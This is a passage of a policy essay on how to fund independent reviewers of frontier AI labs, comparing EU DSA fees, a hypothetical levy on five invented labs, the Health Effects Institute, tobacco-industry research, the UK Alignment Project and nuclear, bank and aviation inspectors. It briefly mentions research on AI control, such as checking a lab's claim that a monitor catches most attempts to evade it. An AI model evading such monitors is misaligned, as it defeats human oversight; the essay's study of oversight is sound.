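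In 2025 the Commission charged companies €54.8 million to cover its costs for 2026, and they all paid on time. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) also reports that the Commission had expected to spend €58.2 million on this work in 2025 but spent €42.6 million, partly because it hired staff later than planned. It must take the €15.7 million surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027. This is fair to the companies, but it stops the Commission from building a reserve when it underspends.

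Companies can comment on a provisional bill but have no formal say in the Commission's budget or investigations. They can also sue, and in September 2025 TikTok and Meta won challenges to their 2023 fees. The EU General Court's *Judgment of the General Court* (2025) was based on how the Commission had counted TikTok's users. Platforms counted their users in different ways, and some withheld their figures as confidential, so the Commission applied a common method with data from two outside firms.

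The court agreed that the Commission could use a common method but found that it should have set out that method in a delegated act, a type of EU rule that the European Parliament and member states' governments can block. The Commission had instead attached the method to each company's bill. The court annulled TikTok's bill for that reason and did not rule on the company's other objections, including one to the profit cap.

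The court kept TikTok's fee in force for up to 12 months after the judgment becomes final, because immediate refunds could have left the Commission without money for supervision. The Commission appealed, so the judgment is not yet final. By March 2026 there were eleven cases about the fee, covering bills from three years. MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026) adds that companies object to the user counts and to the use of group-wide profit.

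The sums are small for companies of this size. Meta expected a bill of €11 million, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). A lab might likewise spend more contesting an AI levy than paying it, if it hoped to weaken the body the levy funds. Legislators can make such challenges harder by writing the levy's base and the method for measuring it into the law.

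There is little sign that the fee has made the Commission more lenient. In 2025 it sent more than 80 requests for information, opened four formal proceedings and issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X. That fine came more than two years after the first platforms came under supervision, but the delay may reflect caution or a shortage of staff as easily as capture. The Commission is also a political body with trade interests to protect, so it might go easy on a large American company for reasons unrelated to the fee.

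### Funds and charges for AI

The AI Safety Fund, the existing pooled fund for AI safety research, is voluntary and small. The Frontier Model Forum, the labs' industry body, announced it in 2023 with more than $10 million from the Forum's founding members and several philanthropists. The fund gives research grants and does not pay for regular reviews of labs. An independent organisation, the Meridian Institute, ran it at first, but the Forum later took over. Even if the Forum chooses grants impartially, researchers who want its grants now apply to an organisation that the labs control.

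Tech Policy Press proposed a larger AI Assessment Fund in July 2025. Each leading company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit, advised by industry and civil society, would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. It would rotate assessors who worked with a single company and give them a protected channel for reporting interference.

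Taking the choice of assessor away from the lab is the most valuable part of this plan. Basing the levy on capital spending is less convincing. A lab that rents computing power from a cloud company may have little capital spending of its own, because the cloud company buys the chips and buildings. Two labs could therefore train equally dangerous models and owe very different amounts.

Contributions would also be voluntary, so this is a pooled donation rather than a levy. A lab could leave the fund after a harsh assessment. Britain gave up on voluntary payments from gambling operators even though its regulator could insist that they pay something. Tech Policy Press points to a more encouraging precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs set up an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into the TÜV system of safety inspection.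 But boiler owners had a strong interest in strict inspectors because an explosion would wreck their own factories, whereas most of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people outside the lab.

AI companies have started to come under laws that charge for oversight. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act. ChatGPT had 159 million monthly users in the EU, and The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* notes that no other AI chatbot had been designated before. OpenAI must comply by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), and will have to pay the supervisory fee. If OpenAI makes a loss, however, the cap on the fee will reduce it to zero, and other companies will pay for the supervision of ChatGPT. The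 supervision covers matters such as illegal content and elections, but not most of the claims in a lab's risk report.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act comes closer to a levy on frontier labs. The governor signed it in December 2025 and signed a rewritten version on 27 March 2026. The rewritten version takes effect on 1 January 2027. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that developers must pay a pro rata share of the running costs of a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services if they have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had at least $500 million in revenue the previous year. The department can recover unpaid charges and can fine a company $1,000 a day for failing to file its disclosure statement. The power to recover charges matters more,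 because the fine is too small for a large lab to care much about.

Developers cannot choose who works in the office or block its rules, but they have some influence over how often they report to it. A large developer must send the office a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, unless they agree on a different schedule. DWT advises companies to consider asking to report less often.

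The new office will receive reports, monitor compliance and write rules, and developers must describe how they use outside evaluators, but the act doesn't require the office to hire adversarial reviewers of its own. The office could also lose both its powers and its income from the charge if a court struck down the act. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and DWT sees New York's as a prime target.

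### A levy on five labs

How much each lab pays under a pro rata charge depends on the measure used to divide the bill. Suppose five invented labs must fund a review body that needs $60 million a year. One of them, Cedar, trains very large models but uses most of them internally, so it has more computing power than its sales would suggest. The table splits the budget in proportion to revenue, and then in proportion to the computation each lab used for training during the year.

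| Lab | Revenue | Fee by revenue | Training computation (10²⁶ operations) | Fee by computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | $40 billion | $24 million | 40 | $12 million |
| Birch | $30 billion | $18 million | 30 | $9 million |
| Cedar | $20 billion | $12 million | 110 | $33 million |
| Elm | $8 billion | $4.8 million | 12 | $3.6 million |
| Hazel | $2 billion | $1.2 million | 8 | $2.4 million |
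| Total | $100 billion | $60 million | 200 | $60 million |

The levy is small whether it is based on revenue or computation. It takes 0.06% of the labs' combined revenue, and even the $33 million Cedar would pay under a computation-based levy is less than 0.2% of Cedar's revenue. But either base makes the review body depend heavily on one company. Ash supplies 40% of the budget if the levy is based on revenue, and Cedar supplies 55% if it is based on computation.

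Suppose the body has a reserve of $30 million, enough for six months of normal spending, and its largest payer refuses to pay. The reserve would cover the missing payments for 15 months if that payer is Ash, or just under 11 months if it is Cedar. The first judgment on TikTok's EU fee came more than 21 months after the Commission set it, and the appeal has prolonged the dispute. To get through a 22-month dispute without cutting spending, the body would need $44 million in reserve if Ash refused to pay, or about $60 million, a full year's budget, if Cedar did. A 10% surcharge on the levy would take ten years to raise $60 million.

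A cap on each lab's share would reduce the dependence, but others would have to pay the difference. If the revenue levy capped each lab's share at 25% of the budget, Ash, Birch and Cedar would each pay $15 million. Elm's bill would rise from $4.8 million to $12 million and Hazel's from $1.2 million to $3 million. The smaller labs would object, with good reason, since Elm would be paying four times as large a share of its revenue as Ash.

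An EU-style profit cap could make the dependence worse. If Ash made a loss, it would pay nothing, and the other four would have to cover its $24 million. Birch's bill would rise to $30 million, half of the budget.

Revenue is probably the better starting base, because companies already report it to tax authorities and investors. Its main weakness is that a lab like Cedar may earn nothing from its most dangerous models because it never sells them. A levy on computation would cover those models, but the labs hold the records, and the litigation over user counts in the EU suggests that they would dispute how computation is measured. A legislature could combine the two bases. If each supplied half of the budget, Cedar would pay $22.5 million and Ash $18 million, and the largest share paid by any one lab would fall to 37.5%.

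Whatever the levy is based on, the law should require a lab to pay it even while disputing it. The platforms that sued over the EU's fee still paid their 2025 bills on time, so the Commission never had to operate without that money. Requiring payment during disputes would let the review body save its reserve for a lab's bankruptcy or a budget cut by the legislature. If the legislature cut the annual budget from $60 million to $40 million, a $30 million reserve would cover the shortfall for 18 months, provided the legislature could not take the reserve too.

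## Public research councils and jointly funded institutes

Under a levy, a lab no longer controls the payment, but someone still has to decide which critics receive it. UKRI, which includes Britain's seven research councils, makes most of those decisions for the research share of the country's gambling levy. A research council is a public body that gives grants to researchers, most of them at universities. It does not inspect or judge companies, so any criticism comes from the researchers it funds.

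### How a research grant produces criticism

A council publishes a call for proposals that sets out a topic, a budget and a deadline. Researchers send in proposals, other specialists score them (peer review), and the council funds the best ones for a fixed term, often about three years. The researchers normally don't need the council's approval to publish their findings.

If a grant holder discovers that a lab's safety claim rests on a faulty test, the lab can't retaliate by cancelling the grant, because the lab doesn't fund it. The lab also had no say in who received the grant.

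In Britain, a convention called the Haldane principle also keeps ministers from choosing which research proposals to fund. Willetts (2010), then the science minister, told Parliament that researchers are best placed to judge individual proposals, and that a council's priorities within its budget are "not a decision for Ministers". The UK Parliament's *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* requires ministers to "have regard to" the principle when they fund the councils or give them directions. This duty is fairly weak because a minister can consider the principle and still depart from it. Times Higher Education's *Science adviser 'worried' about breaching of Haldane principle* reports that after the science secretary publicly criticised UKRI, the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, called a potential breach "a worry", though she did not single out any minister.

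Ministers can still steer money between broad fields. Times Higher Education's *Is the Haldane Principle obsolete?* quotes the view that governments have a duty to direct money to needs such as clean energy. A minister who disliked criticism of AI labs could therefore move the whole budget to AI for hospitals without interfering in decisions on individual proposals.

Grants are also a slow way to fund reviews of labs, which publish new models and risk reports faster than most councils can run a call for proposals. When a grant runs out, the team breaks up and nobody is responsible for reading the lab's next report. Above all, a grant gives its holder no power to demand evidence, so a lab can ignore a professor's request for training records.

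### The Health Effects Institute

The Health Effects Institute (HEI), a nonprofit in Boston, is the best precedent for a research funder supported jointly by an industry and its regulator. In 1977, US law began to require vehicle makers to test how their emissions affected health. The companies and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) were on poor terms, and *Gaining Sponsor Support, While Maintaining Scientific Independence* (Greenbaum, 2022), written by HEI's president at the time, describes the result as "dueling, defensive science". The head of the EPA and the companies' chief executives looked for a better way, and HEI opened in 1980.

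The Health Effects Institute (HEI) typically gets half of its core funding from the EPA and half from the vehicle industry. The EPA's grant for 2015 to 2020 was $25 million, according to EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019). In 2000 the industry's half came from 28 companies. If they paid equal shares, each supplied less than 2% of HEI's income, so no single company could do much damage by leaving. An AI institute sponsored by five labs would be more vulnerable to losing one of them.

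The EPA and the main industry sponsors agree on the board of the Health Effects Institute (HEI). The board then appoints two scientific committees without consulting the sponsors. A Research Committee chooses and oversees the studies. When a study ends, a Review Committee that had no part in choosing it examines the final report and writes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. In *HEI's Research and Review Processes*, the institute says it publishes the report and commentary together, whether the findings are positive or negative.

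People who commission a study have an incentive to think it turned out well, so it makes sense for others to judge it. METR does not separate commissioning from judging when it designs, runs and writes up its own assessments.

The sponsors keep some influence. They advise on HEI's research plan every five years, when their funding also comes up for renewal, and they could try to keep an awkward topic out of it. But they have no role in selecting, overseeing or evaluating the studies. HEI also refuses to take positions on policy, because its board fears that people would read later results as a defence of its earlier positions.

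It took years to produce much. In 1986 Congress's audit office found 49 projects under way, at an estimated cost of $15 million, and only 4 complete (GAO's *Air Quality Standards*).

### The reanalysis of the air-pollution studies

HEI's best-known project, which was close to an adversarial review, concerned two studies that linked deaths to fine-particle air pollution. The Harvard Six Cities study, which followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years, reported in 1993 that death rates were 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the least polluted. A larger study, using American Cancer Society data on about 552,000 adults, found a 17% difference between its most and least polluted cities. In 1997 the EPA relied partly on these studies to set a new air-quality standard.

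Industry groups and members of Congress wanted to see the raw data. Harvard refused because it had promised the participants confidentiality. When the lead researcher, Douglas Dockery, arrived in Washington to explain this to Congress, he met protesters in white lab coats with signs that read "Harvard, release the data!" Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Prevailing winds* reports that an industry-backed group employed the protesters.

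The EPA urged Harvard and the American Cancer Society to let other analysts in, and both asked HEI to organise a reanalysis. Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) describes the procedure in detail:

- HEI's board appointed a panel of nine experts to oversee the work. It ruled out anyone who had been affiliated with the studies, but not people who had criticised them. Two of the panel's members, Suresh Moolgavkar and Sverre Vedal, had published doubts about this kind of evidence.
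- Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The panel looked for skill and for "an independent and critical perspective", then checked the strongest teams for close ties to the original researchers and for work that advanced a position on the particle standard. It chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.
- All sides signed an agreement on the data. The team got complete access, but had to work in a secure computing facility, protect the participants' identities, and return or dispose of its copies at the end. It could publish all of its methods and results.
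- The original researchers answered questions and commented on the plan, but took no part in the analysis. HEI printed their comments on the results in the same volume as the results themselves.
- A separate panel reviewed the finished work and published a commentary.

The team first audited a sample of the original records and tried to reproduce the published numbers. It found a few minor errors in how the researchers had coded and included participants. It estimated the relative risk of death at 1.28 for the Six Cities study, compared with 1.26 originally, and 1.18 for the American Cancer Society study, compared with 1.17 originally.

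The team then tried to overturn the result by changing the analysis. Adding factors that the original researchers had left out, such as physical activity and marital status, changed little. Allowing for the fall in particle levels during the Six Cities study substantially weakened the association with deaths, though it remained statistically significant. In the larger study, accounting for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant, also weakened the association. The team concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible, but that the original findings stood.

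The check supported the original researchers' result and showed that their critics had been right to ask for it. People with no reason to protect Harvard had the data and failed to overturn the result, which gave readers who distrusted Harvard a much better reason to accept it than another statement from the university would have.

The same arrangement would fit some disputes over AI. A lab can't publish millions of user conversations, but it could let a team audit them in a secure facility and publish the counts. The arrangement fits less well when the finding itself is dangerous, as with a working method for getting bioweapon instructions out of a model.

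The bigger difference is who wanted the check. Carmakers paid for half of HEI, and the disputed claim was that pollution, some of it from their products, killed people, so they had every reason to want a thorough search for errors. Harvard, which held the data, stood to gain if the search found none. In AI, the lab holds the data and claims that its own product is safe. A thorough search can seriously harm the lab, and no rival funder can insist on one. HEI had no power to compel Harvard either. It got the records because the EPA, Congress and industry all pressed for access at once.

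The project also took more than three years, from Harvard's letter to HEI in April 1997 to the report's publication in July 2000. AI labs' safety claims don't stay relevant that long. But choosing people and negotiating access took up nearly a year of that time, until the parties signed the data agreement in March 1998. A standing institute could agree on access terms with each lab in advance and keep several teams ready.

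No one is obliged to act on credible findings. In January 2026 the EPA, still one of HEI's sponsors, decided to stop calculating the economic value of health benefits when it sets air-pollution limits (Feldscher, 2026, *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*).

### The tobacco industry's research council

Industry money had a very different effect in tobacco. In 1954 the heads of the largest US tobacco companies and a public relations executive, John W. Hill, set up the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, later the Council for Tobacco Research. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* recounts that Hill convinced them to support science rather than shun it, and to use it to sow doubt about the link between smoking and disease. The committee hired Robert Hockett as its associate scientific director. He had been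 the first scientific director of a similar body for the sugar industry, according to *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda*.

A funder can mislead the public without corrupting any researcher, through its choice of which studies to fund. If a council paid for fifty sound studies of other causes of lung cancer and none of smoking, every paper could pass peer review and the public would still get the wrong idea. A fund run by AI labs could likewise support excellent work on bioweapon filters and never pay anyone to check how the labs measure their own research speed.

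The council lasted more than forty years. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* explains that a legal settlement dissolved it in 1998, along with two other industry research bodies, and that a 2006 ruling barred US tobacco companies from re-creating them.

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) and the Council for Tobacco Research both used industry money to study that industry's products. The tobacco companies funded their council alone, whereas HEI had a co-funder with opposing interests and its sponsors could not choose the people who selected its studies.

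Public funders can also involve an industry in planning research, sometimes for sensible reasons. The US National Cancer Institute invited tobacco companies to help plan its programme to develop a less hazardous cigarette. The companies knew the product and would have to implement any improvement. The same is true of AI labs today. The risk is that a programme planned with the industry will fund work on making the product safer but spend little on checking whether the industry's existing claims are true.

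### Social Science One and Facebook's data

In 2018 Facebook announced that it would give academics data on how people used links and posts through Social Science One. Charitable foundations supported the research, so Facebook did not control the grants, but the researchers still depended on the company for data.

Facebook did control the data, and more than a year and a half later it had still not released the full set it had promised. Researchers had a "light" version that was "extremely limited in scientific value", according to a statement on the website of the Social Science Research Council, a nonprofit that had helped start the project. The foundations had planned to support the project for only a year, and Social Science One and Facebook thanked them in a joint statement as their part ended.

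Facebook supplied a fuller dataset in February 2020. In September 2021, The New York Times' *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers* (2021) reported that the data covered only about half of Facebook's US users. The company had accidentally left out people with no detectable political leanings, a serious omission for research on elections and misinformation. Fabio Giglietto, an academic in Italy, first noticed the problem, and Facebook apologised (ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021)).

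By then dozens of papers had used the data. Gary King, the Harvard professor who co-chaired the project, said nobody could tell how much the error mattered until Facebook sent a corrected version, according to a press report quoted in Slashdot's *Facebook Admits It Sent Misinformation Researchers Flawed Data*.

An extract prepared by a lab can omit relevant records without any bad faith. Anthropic's own staff overlooked a set of transcripts when they first searched for security incidents, and an outsider working from the extract they had prepared would have missed it too. Krewski's team could audit a sample of original records. It could not do this for the air-quality data in the American Cancer Society study, so it built a new set from historical measurements. Nobody outside an AI lab could rebuild the lab's internal logs this way.

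### Public grants for AI safety research

The Alignment Project is the largest recent public programme of this kind in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also tests frontier models, launched it in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 the total was £27 million, and the institute had funded 60 projects, mostly with grants of £50,000 to £1 million.

AI companies supply part of the money. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total. The other funders include Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, along with charities and public bodies from Britain, Canada and Australia (UK AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*).

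The institute picked the 60 from more than 800 applications. It shortlisted 101, helped those applicants improve their plans, and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. OpenAI said its money would not influence this process (Business Today, 2026). That is easy to believe for the first round, because OpenAI joined only when the institute announced the winners.

Anthropic, however, had been a funder from the start. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score applications "according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. A lab could therefore give a low score to a proposal for research that would attack its safety claims. There is no sign that Anthropic did this. HEI's sponsors can't score proposals at all, and that rule would be simple to copy.

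The advisory board also has links to labs. One member is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. Another, Zico Kolter, was on OpenAI's board when the project began, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The UK government's press release, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, describes him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Kolter is well qualified to advise on alignment, but it is odd that a release about OpenAI's donation omits this connection to OpenAI.

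In the same release, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain can only "unlock the full power of AI if people trust it". The EPA and the carmakers wanted different answers from HEI, but the government and the labs would both like the public to feel reassured, so joint funding gives less protection here.

The programme was quick by academic standards but not compared with the pace of AI development. Applications opened on 30 July 2025, and the institute announced the awards nearly seven months later, on 20 February 2026. Anthropic published risk reports in February and August 2026. At the programme's pace, a researcher who applied for funding to criticise the first report would probably not have received the money before the second was published.

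Continued funding is also uncertain. The government promised another round for summer 2026, but a later notice on the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Grant holders normally receive their money monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. This reasonably protects taxpayers, but it makes the grant less secure than a lump sum, and a small group with no reserves may struggle to pay its staff while it waits.

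The money comes with computing power, credits for using models and advice from the institute's researchers, but the guidance doesn't promise access to unreleased models, training records or lab staff. The fund also aims to develop ways of making AI safer, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas*, and the three projects the institute singled out fit that aim. One is a new design for a more trustworthy AI system, another applies the economics of incentives to controlling AI, and the third tries to make training more predictable. These projects may be valuable, but none of them tests what a lab has said about its own models.

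The institute has also run a smaller programme of 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, but the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* shows that the grants were for protecting infrastructure and other systems that society relies on.

In the United States, the National Science Foundation awarded $10.9 million in 2023 for research on safe machine learning. It ran the programme with Coefficient Giving, then under a different name, so the programme also had a link to Anthropic's investors. In July 2025, the White House called for more funding of AI safety research. In the EU, METR works for the European AI Office under a contract to answer the office's questions, which gives METR less freedom to pursue its own questions than a grant would.

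### Would grant holders attack a lab's claims?

Some researchers already review frontier labs where they can do so without the lab's help. *SpecEval*, for example, needed only the labs' published specifications and access to their models. A research council could fund much more of this work.

Even this access depends partly on the labs. Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024) found that researchers who tested models could lose their accounts when developers enforced their terms of service, and that few developers offered an adequate way to appeal. Most also gave too little information about changes to their models, so a second team might unknowingly test a different system.

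Grant holders find it much harder to challenge claims about what happens inside a lab. A researcher who wants to study training records needs the lab's permission, and will probably need it again the next year. The grant protects their salary, but the lab could still end the research by refusing further access after a harsh paper.

Researchers' job prospects are a further problem. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Hatheway (2026) writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight to the private sector, and that the academics who stay rely on companies for computing power, which affects the questions they ask. Doctoral students and other junior researchers do much of the daily work on a grant, and they are the people most likely to apply to a lab soon. A student can protect a future job by choosing a different thesis topic, without suppressing any findings.

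The strength of this effect is unclear. Finding a subtle flaw in a lab's work might impress the lab, and labs hire people who have criticised them. Publicly accusing a company of misleading its customers seems less likely to help someone get hired. Senior academics with permanent posts have less to lose, as do statisticians, accountants and others whose careers don't depend on AI. The Health Effects Institute found its reanalysts at universities in another country, and had a statistician examine an epidemiologist's result.

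### Paying for replication and refutation

Ordinary peer review discourages attempts to check labs' results because it rewards novelty. The Alignment Project's guidance, for example, asks for projects that "go beyond incremental improvements". That is a sensible way to find new ideas, but a proposal to repeat a lab's experiment and see if the result holds up would score badly.

A research council could fund replications through a separate call. It would list specific claims, such as a lab's finding that a monitor catches 95% of attempts to evade it, and ask teams to reproduce or refute them. Reviewers would score applicants on skill, independence and the quality of the test, and ignore novelty. A tenth of the Alignment Project's £27 million could have paid for nine such projects at £300,000 each.

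The payment should be the same whatever the team finds. A bonus for refuting a claim would encourage the team to report trivial or imaginary faults. The council could instead commit to publishing every result, as HEI does, and have people who did not commission the work judge it once it is finished. It could also assign two teams to work separately on the most important claims, since a disagreement between them would show where the evidence was weak.

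Junior researchers would probably find it easier to take part if the council chose the target, because they would be carrying out a check assigned by a public body rather than deciding for themselves to spend two years attacking a company. The council could also let them publish under the team's name, provided a senior researcher signed the report and took responsibility for it.

For claims that depend on internal records, the lab would have to agree to an audit before the council chose a team, so that it couldn't hold out for a friendlier team. The agreement should let the team choose which records to sample, and give the lab a right of reply in the published report but no right to block publication. If a lab declines, the council's one modest form of pressure is to publish a list of the claims it tried to check and the labs that refused.

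## Inspectorates with standing powers

An inspectorate is a public body with standing legal powers to enter, examine and report on the organizations it oversees. Unlike a research council, it can make a lab open its records, and a company that shuts it out breaks the law.

A contractor may see as much as an inspector on a given day. METR's team has had employee-like access at Anthropic since October 2026, but only because Anthropic agreed to it. An inspector can enter and demand records without the company's agreement. An inspectorate is also permanent, so it returns each year regardless of what it has reported. If an inspector finds a serious fault, they can refer it to officials with the power to fine, restrict or close the company.

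Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but Julie Andersen Hill, a banking-law scholar and dean of law at the University of Wyoming, thinks the two jobs are fundamentally different. Bank examiners can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth or change its managers, and in extreme cases they can close it. Amodei's evaluators could only investigate and report. Hill says evaluators look much like an internal compliance department if the lab picks them, limits what they see and may ignore their conclusions. Her comments come from 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese account of a CNBC story.

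Hill also concedes that examiners failed to prevent major bank collapses. Legal powers give inspectors access, but inspectors still have to notice a fault and be willing to act on it.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's nuclear power plants, has posted full-time inspectors at the plants since the late 1970s. Each site has at least two. They attend the plant's morning meetings, walk through the control room, watch staff test pumps and valves, and read workers' reports of problems. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices visit to examine particular subjects, such as radiation protection.

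Federal rules require the plant to give resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to the same security and safety checks. Plant staff may not warn each other that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to. That rule would be worth adapting for AI, because a lab that can watch which files an evaluator opens gets the same kind of warning. The evaluator would need a way to search records without the lab watching.

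Resident inspectors report to a supervisor in a regional office and can spend no more than seven years at one site. The NRC grades their findings by colour, from green for minor problems to red for the most serious, and a worse grade brings more inspections. The inspectors can't close a plant themselves, but the NRC can, and in 1987 it shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty.

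The law requires the NRC to recover almost its whole budget in fees from the industry, including a yearly charge of roughly $5 million per reactor and an hourly rate that covers the resident inspectors' time. A plant therefore pays for its own inspections, but it can't refuse to pay or choose a cheaper inspector. Congress still decides each year how much the NRC may spend.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

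In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid from the cooling water had leaked from a cracked nozzle and eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a centimetre thick still held back the pressurised water.

The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the site. Congress's audit office found in 2004 that the inspectors had seen warning signs, such as filters that kept clogging, but had not recognised their significance. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, had also given the NRC false information about its checks of the lid, and paid $28 million in 2006 to avoid prosecution. Nobody can examine the lid closely while the reactor is running, so the NRC had relied partly on the company's account. Reviewers of an AI lab often have to rely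 partly on the lab's account too when they ask about a training run that has already finished.

The NRC's head office also had a chance to stop the reactor. In August 2001, after similar cracks had appeared at other plants, it asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for a planned shutdown in the spring. NRC staff drafted an order to close the plant, then dropped it and agreed to a shutdown on 16 February 2002. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the NRC had made this decision largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The inspector general also thought that the NRC had in effect demanded absolute proof of danger before acting. The NRC's chairman rejected the criticism.

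FirstEnergy had no contract or access to withhold from the NRC, so the NRC mostly lacked the incentives that make a hired reviewer lenient. Its staff seem to have given in because a shutdown had an obvious and immediate cost, while the danger was uncertain. An official deciding whether to delay a lab's most profitable model would face the same choice.

After the incident, the NRC required more frequent inspections of reactor lids, trained its inspectors to recognise this kind of corrosion and fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million. In 2010 an inspection at the same plant found cracked nozzles in the replacement lid before they caused comparable damage. These measures seem to have worked for this particular fault. It is harder to know whether the NRC would now close a plant on incomplete evidence.

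### Examiners inside banks

Several federal agencies place examiners in the largest American banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency supervises national banks and charges them fees based mainly on their size. The Federal Reserve supervises the companies that own the banks and pays for the work from its own income. Examiners read internal reports, interview staff and test samples of loans. They send the bank a list of problems to fix, and an agency can follow up by issuing formal orders, imposing fines or removing executives.

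In 2009 the president of the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had not done more before the financial crisis. Beim's team interviewed about two dozen people, most of them New York Fed staff. The team's report described excessive deference to the banks and a fear of speaking up inside the Fed. Staff held back opinions that differed from their managers', and the search for consensus weakened criticism. One person described seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job.

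The examiners had the powers that Hill describes but were reluctant to use them. In 2014 ProPublica and *This American Life* published secret recordings by Carmen Segarra, an examiner whom the New York Fed had placed at Goldman Sachs and later fired. In one recording, a colleague worries that pressing Goldman about a deal might discourage it from disclosing such things in future, even though the Fed could legally demand the information. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed Segarra for criticising Goldman.

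An embedded team can also be placed in the wrong part of a company. JPMorgan lost about $6 billion in 2012 on trades by its chief investment office. The New York Times reported that about 110 examiners from the two agencies worked inside the bank, but none in that office. Inspectors at an AI lab might likewise concentrate on the next public release and miss a more capable model that the company uses only internally.

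Reformers have tried to put more distance between examiners and banks. Since 2005, a bank's senior examiner has had to wait a year before taking a job there. After the crisis, the Fed moved more decisions about the largest banks to a committee run from Washington, whose members don't work inside the banks. Rotation is still incomplete. *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that Congress's audit office again raised concerns about the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, another bank supervisor, which does not require the case managers on its supervisory teams to rotate.

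The reforms did not make supervisors consistently forceful. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times the average for similar banks. The Fed's own review found that supervisors had identified problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, partly blamed an earlier policy change that had encouraged a less assertive approach.

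The same dispute continues. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise a bank and escalate that criticism. Under these policies, examiners keep their on-site posts and their right to see records, but they need a stronger case before they can object.

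Bank examination seems to reduce risk, even with these failings. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking*, John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche (2021) studied a natural experiment from 1983, when a federal office that supervised savings institutions in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas and most of its staff quit instead of moving. Examinations fell sharply. The institutions the office oversaw then took more risks than similar ones elsewhere, and more of them failed.

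### Boeing's engineers and the aviation regulator

In June 2026, three months before his essay on embedded evaluators, Amodei called for the government to have a legal power to block dangerous AI deployments (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). According to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Anthropic's accompanying framework proposes testing in the style of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA must certify an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. It has far too few engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf.

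Before 2009, the FAA chose the Boeing engineers who did this work. After that, Boeing chose them, subject to FAA oversight, and they reported to Boeing managers. An international review in 2019 found that an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw roughly 1,500 of these Boeing employees. When Boeing surveyed them in 2016, 39% of respondents reported perceiving undue pressure.

They helped to certify software on the 737 MAX that could push the nose down based on a single sensor. Boeing made the software about four times as powerful during development, and key FAA staff did not learn of the change. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training. After a MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem. It let the aircraft keep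 flying while Boeing worked on a fix. A second MAX crashed in Ethiopia the following March, bringing the death toll to 346.

The FAA had the power to block the aircraft throughout, but it had delegated so much of the technical work that it did not understand what it was approving. It then hesitated to use that power, as the NRC had at Davis-Besse.

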